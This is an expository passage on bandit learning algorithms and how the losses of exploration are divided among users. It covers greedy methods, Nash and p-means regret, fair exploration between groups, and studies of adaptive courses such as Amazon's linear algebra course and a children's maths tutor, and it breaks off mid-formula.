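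In the earlier example of beginners and advanced students, let $x$ be +1 for students who did well on the pre-test and −1 for the others. If the predicted advantage of lesson B is $\beta x$, then unless $\beta$ is zero, it is positive for one group and negative for the other, so each lesson always has some students.

But suppose lesson B might also be better or worse for everyone. Its predicted advantage is then $c + \beta x$, and if $c$ is negative enough, nobody gets B. The condition rules out such a constant, or intercept. Raghavan and colleagues point out that it also requires each option to be best for a fixed share of people. The result therefore doesn't apply to the original two-lesson course, where one lesson is better for everyone.

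Kannan and colleagues needed much less variety. In their model, an opponent chooses the features to make learning as hard as possible, and then a small random change with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each feature. If the same weights apply to every option, the greedy algorithm can start without any data, and its regret is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{\sigma^2}$$

for $T$ people and $d$ features, ignoring logarithms. Sharing the weights means that results from one option also help to predict the others. If a video and a written explanation differ only in length and difficulty, for instance, students' results with the video also help to predict how well the explanation will work. Halving the random variation makes the bound four times as large.

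If each option has its own weights, the algorithm needs a warm start with some results for every option. The number needed doesn't depend on how many people come later, but it grows as the variation shrinks. With too few results, in some cases the algorithm has a substantial chance of settling permanently on the wrong option, which makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$. The warm start therefore shifts part of the burden to the earlier people who supply those results.

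For shared weights, Raghavan and colleagues proved that under similar random variation, the greedy algorithm's regret, averaged over a range of possible weights, is nearly the lowest any algorithm can achieve. That regret is at most about $T^{1/3}$, or 100 instead of 1,000 for a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof works because sufficiently varied data can replace the data another algorithm would have collected, though more data are needed. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) presents a later version of the result.

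*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that these findings make deliberate exploration unnecessary in most cases. Slivkins and colleagues studied exactly when the greedy algorithm succeeds in the long run, for any problem with a finite set of possible reward patterns. The algorithm succeeds if learning the true expected reward of an inferior option is always enough to show that the option is inferior. For example, if a school knew that its two lessons' pass rates added up to 120%, finding that one lesson had a 50% pass rate would show that the other had a better one, 70%.

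Usually the school doesn't know this. If 50% of students pass after the first lesson, it could still be the better one, because perhaps only 40% would pass after the second. More results from the first lesson can't rule this out. Slivkins and colleagues call this imagined case a decoy. When a decoy exists, the greedy algorithm has some chance, possibly very small, of using the worse option forever.

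They found decoys in almost all cases of several common bandit problems without user features. With user features, the greedy algorithm seems to need both varied users and a simple formula that links everyone's results. If the school assumes only that similar students get similar results from similar lessons, the algorithm can nearly always fail. It is certain to succeed in the long run only when the problem is so easy that almost any reasonable algorithm would too.

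The greedy algorithm often does well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which it beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. Since a designer may not know in advance whether the users are varied enough, Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts without deliberate exploration and keeps checking whether each option is getting enough varied data. If one isn't, it switches to an algorithm that explores.

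In 1,000 simulated problems that met the variety condition, Greedy-First never switched to exploring. When the researchers added an intercept, it switched in only 69 or 139 of 1,000 runs, depending on the set-up, and had the lowest regret of all the algorithms they compared. The purely greedy algorithm did very badly in those problems because a minority of its runs failed and had very high regret.

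Even when greedy choice works, it removes only the extra loss from choosing options that look worse. The first users' treatment still depends on very little data, and some people can keep getting the wrong treatment indefinitely. Bastani and colleagues tested the algorithms on records of patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner, with the algorithms choosing a low, medium or high dose for each patient. The greedy algorithm made the fewest mistakes over the available patients, but it never chose the high dose, which a very small number of them needed. Greedy-First switched to exploration and made more mistakes overall, although it would have overtaken the greedy algorithm with enough patients. The comparison counted every wrong dose equally, and the greedy algorithm would have done poorly if mistakes were more harmful for the patients who needed the high dose.

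## How the loss is divided among users

Total regret doesn't show who bears the loss, so some researchers have looked for measures that account for how evenly a system treats its users over time. Others have compared how much different groups of users, such as older and younger patients, lose while the system learns.

### Three ways to score the same 1,000 students

Average regret is the total regret divided by the number of users. In the trial, fifty students get a lesson with a 50% pass rate, fifty get one with a 70% pass rate, and the other 900 get whichever did better. The expected loss is 13.3 passes, so average regret is about 0.0133. Average regret would be the same if every student's chance of passing fell by 1.33 percentage points. But in the trial, the first hundred students lose ten points each on average, while the other 900 lose less than half a point.

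Simple regret is the expected loss of the last user alone. A school could toss a coin for each of the first 999 students and then give student 1,000 the lesson with the better results. By then it would almost certainly know which lesson was better, so its simple regret would be practically zero, even though about 100 fewer students would have passed than if all had received the better lesson. This measure suits a company that cares only about choosing the best of several designs, but it is a poor guide for a school, which runs the test on its own students.

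Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that a high average is possible even if the drugs in a trial are "inconsiderately tested on an initial set of patients". They propose Nash regret instead:

$$\mathrm{NR}_T = \mu^* - \left(m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_T\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best option's expected reward, and $m_t$ is the expected reward of user $t$ before anyone knows which option the system will choose. The geometric mean of the $T$ values of $m_t$ is the $T$-th root of their product. If two students each have a 60% chance of passing, the geometric mean is 60%. If one has a 20% chance and the other is sure to pass, the ordinary average is still 60%, but the geometric mean is only about 45%. The geometric mean is never above the ordinary average, so Nash regret is never below average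 regret.

Economists call this geometric mean Nash social welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. They value it because it obeys several plausible axioms. Swapping two people's results doesn't change the score. Doubling everyone's reward doesn't change which of two policies scores higher. If a new policy leaves some people's results unchanged, those results don't affect whether it scores higher than the old one. Moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score.

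The score also falls if a better-off user loses much more than a worse-off user gains. Suppose one student has a 70% chance of passing and another has 50%. Lowering the first student's chance by ten percentage points raises the score only if the second student's chance rises by more than 8.3 points. If the second student had started at 10%, a rise of 1.7 points would be enough. The measure therefore justifies large sacrifices only for people whose expected reward is very low.

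### Whether Nash regret protects early users

In the two-lesson trial, if a coin flip decides which lesson each of the first hundred students gets, Nash regret is about 0.0140, barely higher than the average regret of 0.0133. When expected rewards differ only moderately, the geometric mean falls below the ordinary average by roughly the variance divided by twice the average. Here the variance is tiny, because a tenth of the students have an expected pass rate of 60% and the rest have about 69.6%.

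The school would choose the same trial length whether it minimized average regret or Nash regret. With 20, 50 and 80 students per lesson, average regret is 0.0220, 0.0133 and 0.0167, and Nash regret is 0.0222, 0.0140 and 0.0177, so 50 is the best of the three on both measures.

Average regret and Nash regret diverge when some users have an expected reward near zero. If fifty of the 1,000 students were certain to get a lesson with a 1% pass rate and the rest got the 70% lesson, average regret would be 0.035 and Nash regret 0.134. Sawarni, Pal and Barman (2023), in *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits*, point out that one user with an expected reward of zero reduces the geometric mean to zero. They say a reward "very close to zero" has the same effect, but with many users it has to be extraordinarily close. If one student had a one-in-a-million chance of passing and the other 999 had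 a 70% chance, Nash regret would be only 0.009, less than in the trial of fifty.

Nash regret also depends on whether the school assigns lessons by lottery. Suppose nobody could pass with the weaker lesson. If a coin toss for each of the first hundred students decided who got it, each would have an expected pass rate of 35%, and Nash regret would be about 0.05. If the school instead gave it to every second student on the list, the same number would be expected to fail, but Nash regret would be 0.7, the worst possible. A student given the weaker lesson would fail under either method, and may see little difference between them.

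Barman and colleagues' algorithm relies on such a lottery. It starts by choosing options at random for

$$16\sqrt{\frac{kT\log T}{\log k}}$$

rounds, where $k$ is the number of options and $T$ the number of users. During this phase everyone has one chance in $k$ of getting the best option. Since the model doesn't allow negative rewards, everyone's expected reward is at least $1/k$ of the best. The algorithm then always chooses the option with the highest Nash confidence bound, which is

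$$\hat\mu + 4\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu\,\log T}{N}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the option's average result so far and $N$ is the number of users who got it. The margin shrinks with the average result, so an option that has helped nobody gets no margin at all and the system drops it.

For two lessons and 1,000 students, the opening phase should last about 2,260 rounds, which is more rounds than there are students. The system would therefore choose every student's lesson by coin toss, and about 100 fewer students would pass than if all had taken the better lesson. The opening phase ends before the last student only if there are more than about 6,500 students. With a million, it takes about 101,000 rounds, in which about 50,500 students get the weaker lesson and about 10,100 fewer pass. By Lai and Robbins's long-run formula, a system that minimised total regret would give the weaker lesson to only about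 158 of the million.

An improved version in the same paper keeps choosing at random until one option's total reward exceeds $3{,}780\ln T$. For a school with 1,000 students, that total is about 26,000 passes, so every student would be assigned at random. With a million students, the random phase lasts about 149,000 rounds, even longer than in the original version. Barman and colleagues chose these constants to make their proofs work, and a designer could probably use much smaller ones. But even a short random phase doesn't favour the first students. About 50 of the first hundred get the weaker lesson, compared with about 23 in the idealised run of the upper-confidence-bound rule.

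The opening phase prevents the system from deliberately giving a particular user a worthless option. The standard upper-confidence-bound rule can do this because it has to try every option once, and Barman and colleagues show that it has no meaningful guarantee on Nash regret. With thousands of options, however, a random choice is hardly better than a worthless one. Sawarni and colleagues address this problem for cases where a few features determine each option's reward. In half of the opening rounds, on average, their system draws from a small set of options that together represent the centre of the range. With three features, every user's expected reward is then at least an eighth of the best option's, however many options there are.

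### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Nash regret belongs to a larger family of measures, which Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, call p-means regret. They replace the geometric mean with

$$\left(\frac{m_1^p + m_2^p + \dots + m_T^p}{T}\right)^{1/p}$$

where a lower $p$ gives more weight to the users with the lowest expected rewards. Setting $p$ to 1 gives average regret, and as $p$ approaches zero the result approaches Nash regret. At the lower extreme, only the worst-off user counts.

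In the trial of fifty, regret on this scale rises from 0.013 at $p = 1$ to 0.024 at $p = -10$. If only the worst-off student counts, it is 0.1, because the first student has a 60% chance of passing instead of 70%. The school can't guarantee that student a better chance, since it has no results yet. Its regret would also be 0.1 if it tossed a coin for all 1,000 students. So a measure that considers only the worst-off gives the school no reason to help anyone else.

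A designer could choose an intermediate value of $p$, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one. The opening phase has to be even longer when $p$ is well below zero. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm uses the results to determine when to end this phase, and can then continue with an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule. For two lessons described by two features, its published stopping rule still requires more than 12,000 rounds.

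### Scoring the sequence that actually happened

Barman and colleagues average over all the ways the learning process might have gone before they multiply. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, reverses the order:

$$\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\left(q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T\right)^{1/T}\right]$$

Here $q_t$ is the true expected reward of the option that user $t$ gets. The formula takes the geometric mean of $q_t$ within each possible sequence, then averages over sequences. Ghosh uses this order because patients in a clinical trial go through one irreversible series of treatments, so it doesn't help them that other runs of the same algorithm might have gone better.

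This removes the advantage of a lottery. A student who draws the weaker lesson counts as having a 50% chance of passing, not 60%. Regret in the trial of fifty is about 0.0150 however the school assigned the lessons, which is again a small change.

Ghosh also studies the regret of individual sequences without averaging across them, which is more informative for the school. In about 98% of cases, the trial picks the better lesson and regret is about 0.012. In the other 2%, the remaining 900 students all get the weaker lesson and regret is about 0.19. Regret based on the ordinary average would separate the two cases just as well (0.010 and 0.190), so the benefit comes from looking at each case separately, not from using the geometric mean.

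Ghosh's measure works only if every option has some value. Suppose one patient in a million gets a drug that does nothing. That patient's reward of zero makes the whole product zero, so the trial scores as badly as if nobody had benefited. A system that doesn't know which drug is worthless has to try it to find out, and Ghosh proves that no such system can bring regret to zero in every case. He therefore assumes that every option's expected reward is above some minimum. The system doesn't need to know this minimum, and the minimum has little effect on the bound when there are many users.

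Under that assumption, the best achievable regret shrinks at about the same rate as under Barman and colleagues' definition. Ghosh's algorithm starts by trying all the options in turn, instead of at random, until one reaches the same total reward of $3{,}780\ln T$. In his simulations, with 25 options and up to 10,000 rounds, his measure gave higher regret than the older one, but the gap narrowed with more rounds. The opening phase would have lasted more than 10,000 rounds at the published threshold, so the simulations presumably used a lower one.

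These measures all require expected rewards of at least zero, so they cannot handle an option that does more harm than good. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this requirement is natural in clinical trials, where researchers have already screened the treatments and expect them to help on average. But the model excludes the patients who most need protection, those who are given a harmful treatment before anyone knows it is harmful.

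### When one group does all the exploring

The loss can also fall unequally on groups who use a system at the same time. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study this with a grouped bandit, a bandit problem in which each user belongs to a known group and some options may be open only to certain groups. They measure each group's regret, the part of the total regret its members bear.

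Their simplest example has two equally large groups and three options. Suppose a hospital has a new drug that anyone can take. Patients in group A can otherwise take a drug with an average benefit of 0.5. Patients in group B have a better alternative, with an average benefit of 0.7, which patients in group A are allergic to. The new drug has no benefit, but the hospital doesn't know this. Patients' results follow a bell curve with a variance of one.

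A patient in group A loses 0.5 from each trial of the new drug, and a patient in group B loses 0.7. If each group had to learn alone, its long-run minimum number of trials would be $2\ln T$ divided by the square of that loss, or about $8\ln T$ for group A and $4.1\ln T$ for group B. Group A needs more trials because a smaller difference between drugs takes more evidence to detect.

If the groups share their results, $8\ln T$ trials are enough for both. The total loss is lowest if group A does all of them, because its patients lose less in each trial. Group B then learns that the new drug is useless after few of its own patients, if any, have taken it. Group A loses exactly as much as it would have lost alone.

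Baek and Farias show that a refined upper-confidence-bound rule produces the same result even if the hospital doesn't intend it. The new drug's optimistic score rises slowly while nobody takes it. When the score passes 0.5, the next patient in group A gets the drug, and the poor result pushes the score down again. The score therefore rarely reaches 0.7, the level at which a patient in group B would get the drug. In simulations with 3,000 patients, group B's regret stopped growing after about 200 patients, while group A's continued to rise.

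If one group's best option is worse than every other group's, that group provably gains nothing from sharing results under any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret. Its members do the exploring because they have the least to lose from each trial.

The conflict disappears if the shared drug is the best one for group A. Group A's patients then take the drug anyway, and group B learns from their results without making them worse off.

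### A bargain between the groups

Baek and Farias look for a fairer division in the theory of bargaining. In 1950 Nash asked how two parties should divide the gains from cooperating if each could also walk away. He proposed four conditions:

- No other agreement should make one party better off without making another worse off.
- Parties in identical positions should get the same.
- The units in which each party measures its gains shouldn't matter.
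- Removing an agreement that nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the outcome.

Only one solution meets all four, and it is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains.

If the two groups don't reach an agreement, each learns alone, so a group's gain from an agreement is the regret it avoids by sharing results. If group B does a share $s$ of the $8\ln T$ trials, group A gains $4s$ and group B gains $2.86 - 5.6s$, both in multiples of $\ln T$. The product of the two gains is largest when $s$ is about 0.26, where group B does half as many trials as it would alone.

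| Arrangement | Group A's regret ÷ ln T | Group B's regret ÷ ln T | Total ÷ ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Bargaining solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

The total loss is about 10% higher than the minimum, and group A's loss is about a quarter lower. In the simulation with 3,000 patients, total regret rose by only 4.7%.

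This product changes the outcome much more than the one in Nash regret because it multiplies gains from cooperating rather than expected rewards. A patient in group A who gets a reasonably good drug has an expected reward well above zero, so the unequal burden barely affects Nash regret. But the group gains nothing from cooperating, so the product of the gains is zero.

Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB, continually updates its estimates of the rewards and of each group's fair share of the trials. When a patient arrives, the algorithm assigns an option worth exploring if the patient's group has done less than its share of that option's trials. Otherwise it assigns the option that looks best so far. In the long run, the division of trials matches the bargaining solution.

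They call the part of the total saving that the groups give up for a fairer division the price of fairness. For $G$ groups, it is at most

$$1 - r\,\frac{2\sqrt{G}-1}{G}$$

where $r$ compares the largest gains that different groups could get without making any group worse off than it would be alone. It is the smallest of these gains divided by the largest. In the drug example the limit is about 35%, while the actual price is 14%. Across 500 random problems for each of several group numbers, the median price fell from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with fifty. In problems that Baek and Farias designed to be difficult, it rose from 33% to 52%. A fair division can therefore be expensive, but in the random problems it usually wasn't.

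Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, the blood thinner on which Bastani and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm. The system chose each patient's dose based on a few facts about them. They first divided the patients into three racial groups, labelled A, B and C, which are different from the groups in the drug example.

| Racial group | Regret if learning alone | Regret with lowest total | Regret under the bargaining solution |
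|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |

The policy with the lowest total regret left group C with 90% of the loss. Sharing results cut the regret of groups A and B by more than 92% each, but group C's by only 10%. The bargaining solution roughly tripled group C's gain, from 7.6 to 24.6, and reduced the total gain by less than 1%. Group B took on nearly all the extra burden but still gained the most. Group A had no loss, because its possible gain was so small that any burden would have taken a large share of it.

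Dividing the patients by age made less difference. The gain rose from 13.1 to 15.4 for patients under 70 and fell from 54.9 to 48.7 for older patients, and the total fell by about 6%. The system used age, among other facts, to choose a dose, but it didn't use race. Patients of different races could therefore have identical inputs, which made results from one racial group more directly useful to another.

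These figures are long-run calculations from a model fitted to the records. No patient received a dose chosen by either policy. The figures are also totals for groups of different sizes, so they don't show how much an individual patient would lose. Still, they suggest that if a hospital measured how the loss was divided among patients, it could correct a very unequal division with little overall loss.

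A fair division between groups doesn't protect early users within each group. Under the bargaining solution, the first patients in group B explore more than before, and later patients still benefit. The method also takes each group's options as given. Baek and Farias acknowledge that one group's access to a better drug may be unfair, but they treat this as a separate problem because it would exist even if the hospital already knew how well every drug worked.

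### When more users make things worse

In the drug example, sharing results never leaves a group worse off than learning alone. Raghavan and colleagues found a case where it can. A navigation system directs drivers to a destination across one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them can use either, and these are the only drivers for whom the system has a choice.

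If the system serves everyone, it quickly collects a lot of data about the top bridge. An upper-confidence-bound rule then sends the minority of drivers who have a choice across the bottom bridge, because the system has less data about that one. If the system serves only the minority, it has more data about the bottom bridge and sends these drivers across the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster.

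Raghavan and colleagues prove that in the bad case the minority's regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ when the majority is present and stays below a fixed amount when it isn't. No algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results, because the bridges are so similar that the data can't reliably show which is faster. The harm nearly disappears under the greedy algorithm if users are varied enough.

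The effect is small in absolute terms. In the proof, the bridges' expected rewards differ by $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.001 for a million drivers. Only about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so even if they all took the slower bridge, their total regret would be 2.5. The example proves that extra data can make decisions worse for some people, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss.

Baek and Farias reply that the example is "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges depends on a number of drivers fixed in advance. If the difference stays the same while the number of drivers keeps growing, the system eventually finds the faster bridge. The minority's extra regret then becomes negligible compared with $\ln T$, and in the long run the majority's presence can only help the minority.

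The reply is correct about the long run, but a course or a trial has a limited number of participants. Baek and Farias accept that the majority can harm the minority in the early rounds, and they disregard this loss only because their theory is about what happens as $T$ grows without limit. Those rounds matter most to someone deciding how to treat early users. A designer could check for this harm before release by simulating the system with and without the majority.

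### Whether later users are free riders

In the drug example, group B benefits from group A's trials without doing its share. Jung and colleagues call someone in this position a free rider, like a diner who reads restaurant reviews instead of trying unknown places. In their model, several decision makers face the same options at the same time, and each chooses for itself. The regret of someone who explores alone grows at least in proportion to $\ln T$, but a free rider's regret can stay below a fixed amount.

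In their first method, the free rider uses the explorer's results. At intervals that double in length, it checks whether the explorer has tried every option often enough and runs any missing trials itself. It then uses the option with the best average until the next check. The required number of trials grows only with the logarithm of time, so an explorer with a good learning rule will usually have run enough.

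A free rider may not even need to see the explorer's results. Jung and colleagues prove that it can copy the option the explorer has chosen most often, provided that the explorer is very unlikely to keep losing a fixed share of the possible reward. Standard upper-confidence-bound rules meet this condition. A second school could do well by finding out which lesson most students at the first school took, without seeing any test scores. Copying is riskier if the explorer sometimes stays with a poor option for a long time.

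Later users of a learning system resemble free riders in that they benefit from earlier users' losses and give them nothing in return. The 1,000th student, for example, gets a better lesson because some of the first 999 got worse ones. But Jung and colleagues' free rider chooses for itself and could have explored, whereas the system assigns the student's lesson. The student also can't go back and take an earlier student's place, so it would be strange to blame them for avoiding a burden that nobody offered.

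Later students also do some of the exploring, because a good learning rule never stops testing entirely, so each still bears some risk, though far less than an early student. A true free rider can avoid nearly all the risk because someone else continues to explore.

A school that waits for another school's results before it tries a new lesson is a closer match, because it could choose to run some of the trials itself. If every school waited, none of them would find out whether the lesson works.

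Free riding is harder when people differ. Jung and colleagues show that the free rider then needs to know both the other people's relevant characteristics and their results. If either is missing, its regret can again grow with $\ln T$. Their method also requires that a combination of the other people's characteristics can reproduce the free rider's own. If the first deaf student in a video course is student 900, the earlier results may be of almost no help in choosing a lesson for that student, who then faces much the same risk as student 1.

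## What happened to early students in adaptive courses

In an online course at Amazon where a reinforcement learning system assigned the activities, the first students learned about as much as later ones but did more than twice as many activities. Bassen and colleagues ran the course partly to find out whether early students got a worse policy. Some later studies of adaptive teaching were much larger, and some involved children, but they report much less about who bore the early losses.

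### A linear algebra course for Amazon employees

The course taught three basic skills in at most 90 minutes. Each skill had a video, a written explanation, a worked example and a practice question, making twelve activities of about five minutes each. Students took the same six-question test before and after the activities, and they didn't see their results until the end. The students were Amazon employees who signed up in response to emails over several months, knowing that they were joining an experiment.

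The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the course. For 1,830 people, the learning system chose each activity based on their answers so far and decided when to give the final test. It had to assign at least one activity and couldn't repeat any. Another 91 people did all twelve activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 chose their own path from a menu.

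Written out in full, the system's reward for a student who did $H$ activities was

$$R = 1 + \sum_{p=1}^{6}\max(0,\ o_p - e_p) - 0.2H$$

where $e_p$ is 1 if the student answered question $p$ correctly on the first test and 0 otherwise, and $o_p$ is the same for the final test. A question that the student got right at first and wrong later doesn't count against the system, since the first answer may have been a lucky guess. Three newly correct answers are worth 3.2 points after four activities but only 2 points after ten. An extra activity is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.2 correct answers on average, for example by helping one student in five with one more question.

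Bassen and colleagues had no records of earlier students, so they developed the system on simulated ones. In one simulation, a student either had a skill or didn't, sometimes guessed or made careless mistakes, and could learn the skill during an activity. In the other, ability varied continuously and some questions were harder than others. The system did worse with the second kind of student, whose final results were harder to predict.

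The simulations also helped them choose a learning algorithm. The one they used began to improve after hundreds of decisions, while a common alternative, Q-learning, needed tens of thousands. Even if all 1,830 people had done all twelve activities, the system would have made only about 22,000 choices, so with Q-learning, most of them might have used the system before it began to improve.

In the real course, students who used the system gained significantly more on the test than those who followed the fixed order, and about as much as those who chose for themselves. They did significantly fewer activities than either group. They completed the course about as often as the fixed-order group and more often than the self-directed group.

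The researchers looked for harm to early students by dividing the system's students into successive groups of 100. Learning gains and completion rates stayed level from the first group to the last, and smaller groups gave similar results. But the average number of activities fell from about ten to about four.

At five minutes per activity, early students therefore spent about 50 minutes on activities and later students about 20. The early students still spent ten minutes less than they would have in the fixed-order baseline. But the system's reward was about 1.2 points lower for them than for later students, because each of their six extra activities reduced it by 0.2. Under the designers' weighting, that is as bad as getting 1.2 fewer test questions right, although the test scores show no difference.

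Some students complained that the order seemed haphazard or that lessons repeated the same material. These complaints became rarer over time, and none came from the last 200 students. Of all students, 16% said there were too many activities, compared with 7% of the last 200. The later policy saved time, but more students came to feel that the course was too short, and one asked, "were there only two short videos?"

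### Why the first students got a long course

Bassen and colleagues say that in simulations, earlier versions of the system served the first students worse. They credit the improvement to a more conservative reward, which differed mainly in its timing. The system received one point as soon as it assigned an activity, but lost 1.2 points per activity only after the student took the final test. Over a completed course, this adds up to the formula above, but the immediate points made the system favour longer courses while it was still learning.

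Starting with a long course was fairly safe. Ten of the twelve activities are most of the existing course, and each activity made sense on its own, so an odd order could do only limited harm. The system then gradually learned what to leave out. This approach worked much like a safety floor, but without a guarantee. It would be a bad approach where more is not safer, as with drug doses.

This protection doesn't seem to have slowed the system's learning. Bassen and colleagues chose the reward because, in simulation, the system learned a good policy with it quickly and consistently. They also found that the immediate points led the system to try more varied courses. A student who does ten activities gives the system information about more activities than one who does two. So protecting early users doesn't have to conflict with learning quickly, at least when the cautious choice is also informative.

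### How much the level results prove

Early students learned about as much as later ones, but the results don't show how much they would have learned in another version of the course. If the keenest employees signed up first, they may have done well despite a worse policy. The best check would be to compare the first hundred students with control students who enrolled at the same time. Bassen and colleagues don't report this comparison, and the control groups were too small for it. If people enrolled evenly, only about five fixed-order students and four self-directed ones enrolled alongside each hundred of the system's students.

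The learning gains were also measured only in people who finished, so if bad sequences had driven weaker students away, the average could still have looked normal. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because completion rates stayed level and most people who quit did so soon after the first test. But the reward included no penalty for losing students, and Bassen and colleagues suggest adding one.

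Small losses would be hard to detect. The paper shows the averages for successive groups but no statistical test for a trend. If the gain has a standard deviation of 1.5 questions across students, the difference in average gain between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 0.21, so a real loss of 0.3 questions per early student could easily go unnoticed.

The researchers say they assigned 2.5% of participants to each control group, which would be about 50 of the 1,987 people who enrolled. But the fixed-order group had 91, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The paper doesn't explain it. If more people left the learning system's version before completing enrolment, the comparison between versions may be slightly unfair.

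Even a perfect comparison would describe only one run. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* that running the same bandit algorithm twice on the same population typically gives different results, because chance affects the early rewards, which affect the later choices. They show that ordinary confidence intervals for the average reward can therefore be misleading. With a different first hundred employees, Amazon's system might have gone on to make worse choices.

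The experiment's biggest limitation is the kind of course it tested. The students were working adults who volunteered, and a bad course would have wasted about an hour of their time. An untrained system could do much more damage in a year-long school course, where each topic builds on earlier ones. Bassen and colleagues recommend their method only for courses with many hundreds of students, and they expect it to need more data as the number of skills and activities grows. The evidence that careful design can protect early students is therefore good for short courses but weak for longer ones.

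### Random lessons before the learning starts

Bassen and colleagues cite *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2015), first presented in 2014, for the concern about early students. Mandel and colleagues argued more broadly that the stakes in teaching and medicine were too high to try out many policies on real people, so they recommended learning from existing records.

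One study used Refraction, a game about fractions in which players split laser beams to power spaceships. Many players quit early. The task was to choose six of seven concepts and put them in a good order, and the reward was the number of concepts a player completed after the first. Some concepts had to come before others, which left 560 possible sequences.

For about six weeks, a website gave 11,300 players randomly chosen sequences. Mandel and colleagues used off-policy evaluation on these records to find a promising policy that adapted to each player. They then tested it on 500 players and compared it with random sequences, the game designers' order and the best fixed order found, each given to a separate group of 500. The adaptive policy earned 32% more reward than random choice or the designers' order, which amounted to about 0.38 more concepts per player.

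The policy was trained offline and didn't change during the test, so the test can't compare early and late users of a changing policy. The exploration had already happened, through random choices made for the 11,300 earlier players. If the final policy would have helped them as much as it helped the 500 players who used it, they completed about 4,300 fewer concepts in total than they would have under that policy.

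Early students probably lost little or nothing compared with the existing game. The designers had tested their sequence extensively, but players did slightly worse with it than with random sequences, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Experts may overestimate how well existing practice works.

Mandel and colleagues also checked their candidate policies on separate periods, because different children played at different times, for example during school holidays. Similar changes in who takes a live course could hide or exaggerate a difference between early and late students.

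Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a much larger scale in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*. The CK-12 Foundation, a US non-profit, runs free online science courses. When a student answers a practice question wrongly, the system offers either one form of help or none before a second attempt. The help may be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words or the first letter of the answer.

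From August 2022 to May 2023, the system chose the help at random, first in biology and then in five other courses. Experts had written all of the help, but some of it was worse than no help. After a wrong answer to one question about membrane proteins, 31% of students who got no help succeeded on the second attempt, compared with 77% of those who read a paragraph from the lesson. About 26% succeeded after one of the hints, and about the same share after reading definitions.

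Schmucker and colleagues used the records to learn a policy for choosing the best help for each question. For 1,336 biology questions, they estimated that second attempts succeeded 55% of the time with random help and would succeed 66% of the time with the learned policy. Those records cover about 3.3 million instances of help, so random choice led to roughly 370,000 fewer correct second attempts than the learned policy would have. The effect on whole practice sessions was much smaller, with estimated success rates of 82.0% for random help and 82.7% for the learned policy.

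This loss was spread thinly across the biology students. Each received help about 25 times on average, so good and bad choices partly evened out. In Amazon's course, by contrast, one bad sequence could spoil the whole course. The random policy also stayed the same throughout, so biology students who joined in August and December could expect equally good help. The researchers then compared the finished policy with random help in 166,000 live practice sessions and found that it significantly improved results. They did not compare earlier students with later ones.

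### A live tutor for children

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), Ruan, Nie and colleagues let a system learn while it taught children aged about 9 to 12 to calculate volumes. The children worked through a story with a monster as their guide. When a child wrote to the monster, the system chose whether to reply with a direct hint, a guiding question, general encouragement or a smiley face. It learned from 269 children, and 70 others did the same maths without the story or the guide.

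The reward counted newly correct answers on an eight-question test, with small adjustments for hints and for replies that children marked as helpful. If a child quit, the system lost eight points, the same number it would gain if a child got every question newly right. The reward in Amazon's course had no penalty for quitting.

The system changed its policy 28 times, after about every ten children, but never settled on one. Ruan and colleagues think this was mainly because they added new sources of recruits during the study, so the children's starting scores kept shifting. If one group already knows most of the answers, even a good policy produces small gains and looks worse than it is. Ten children are also too few for a reliable update.

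On average, children with the guide improved by 0.84 questions and the others by 0.44, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 41 children with the lowest starting scores improved by about two questions. Ruan and colleagues don't give detailed results by order of arrival. They say only that, throughout training, children with the guide matched or exceeded the control group's average.

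That suggests the early children weren't harmed, but it doesn't show that the early policy was good. The control group had no guide, so even a guide that chose its replies at random might have done better. Educators and designers had written the replies, which limited how bad a choice could be. As in Amazon's course, the early students were safe partly because the system had few harmful options.

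For a second study, with 35 children, the researchers trained a fixed policy to imitate the average of all the policies from the first study instead of using the latest one. The difference between the groups was again not significant. So there is no clear evidence that later children in the first study benefited from what the system had learned from earlier ones.

### When the whole class is early

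In a small class, the course may end before the system has learned much. Song, Musabirov and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Adaptive Experiments Under Data Sparse Settings*, using a statistics class of 239 students as one example. Each simulated student saw one of several explanations and rated it as helpful or unhelpful. With 30 students and many explanations, Thompson sampling did little or no better than choosing at random, so later students benefited little, if at all, from earlier students' ratings.

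Song and colleagues propose a version of Thompson sampling that drops weak explanations faster. It gives each one the score

$$(1+r)\,r\,\tilde p$$

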